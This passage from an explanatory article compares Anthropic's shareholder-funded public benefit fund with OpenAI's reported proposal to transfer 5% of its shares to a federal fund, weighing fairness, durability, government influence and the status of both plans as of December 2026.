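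Anthropic's approach has one clear advantage in who benefits, because most of a national dividend would go to people who have lost nothing. If Anthropic's fund paid every American an equal share of $4.4 billion, each would get about $13 a year. The same money could give $4,400 each to a million people who had lost their jobs. It could also go to people outside the United States, which would fit Anthropic's stated purpose of benefiting humanity more closely than a dividend for Americans would.

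But nobody has a right to that $4,400, and the company might never pay it. The dividend under OpenAI's proposal would be smaller but more dependable, because once Congress had created the fund, citizens could vote for politicians who promised to protect or raise it. A worker whom Anthropic's board chose not to help would have no such remedy.

OpenAI's plan would also be harder to undo than Anthropic's. Once OpenAI had given shares to a federal fund, it could not take them back on its own, though Congress could change what happened to them. Anthropic has not published any term that would stop it from closing its LLC and cancelling the shares. Doing so would badly damage its reputation, and shareholders who had relied on its statements might sue. Those risks are a deterrent, but they protect the public less than giving the shares to an independent owner would.

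Because the government owns none of the shares, Anthropic's fund avoids the conflict of interest that a government stake would create, and it gives the government no influence over Anthropic. Whether that lack of influence is good depends on how much you trust the administration with it, and Anthropic's models were taken off the market for 18 days in June.

The two arrangements could be combined. Anthropic's board can donate the fund's shares to a third party, presumably including a federal fund if Congress created one. The board might also be able to give them to Trump accounts now, because the Treasury accepts stock in listed companies and Class N shares generally become ordinary listed shares when transferred. Anthropic has not announced plans to do either.

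### What OpenAI said in October

Two days after Anthropic's announcement, the Associated Press article *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported that the leading AI companies had "begun sketching plans" to share their wealth. The companies called this imperative because AI could disrupt people's work and livelihoods. So OpenAI was still making the case for sharing wealth three and a half months after the Financial Times's story.

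The two companies were at different stages, however. The Associated Press described Anthropic as pledging 5% of its shares and OpenAI as exploring ways to share profits. OpenAI had no profits and did not expect any soon, so a promise to share them would have cost it nothing for years. Shares were the only thing of value it could have committed immediately.

OpenAI could reply that it had already done more than Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation's stake of about 26% was far larger than the stake in Anthropic's fund, and it was already set aside for charitable purposes. That is a strong reply on the question of which company is more generous. But it does little to support the July proposal, because the foundation's shares do not give citizens a dividend or a say in how the foundation spends its money.

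Anthropic's fund may have made it easier for OpenAI to give something away. In July, OpenAI's investors and employees could object that they would bear a cost that those of their main competitor, Anthropic, would not. Anthropic's investors and employees have since accepted a similar cost, at least on paper. But the fund also gave OpenAI a more convenient model to copy, which needs no act of Congress and leaves the company in charge. If every lab set up its own fund, the public might get some of the money but would have no common fund and no power over any of them.

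### Where the offer stood in December 2026

As of December 5, 2026, there was no public evidence that OpenAI had transferred shares to the government or signed an agreement to do so. According to a late-October count of federal stakes, all 43 deals were worth about $30 billion in total. A 5% stake in OpenAI alone would have been worth more than that, even at the company's March valuation, so an undisclosed transfer before the count is very unlikely.

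No law had created a fund to receive the shares. Sanders's bill, which was still in committee in August, would take 50%, so it would not enact Altman's plan. Supporters of a 5% fund would probably need to introduce their own bill in the new Congress that begins in January 2027.

It is harder to tell whether the private talks were still going on. The most detailed accounts date from June and July, when a person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary. Nobody had publicly said they were over. Altman had not withdrawn the idea, but he had not published terms for it either. His only reported comment on the 5% stake was that the coverage contained inaccuracies.
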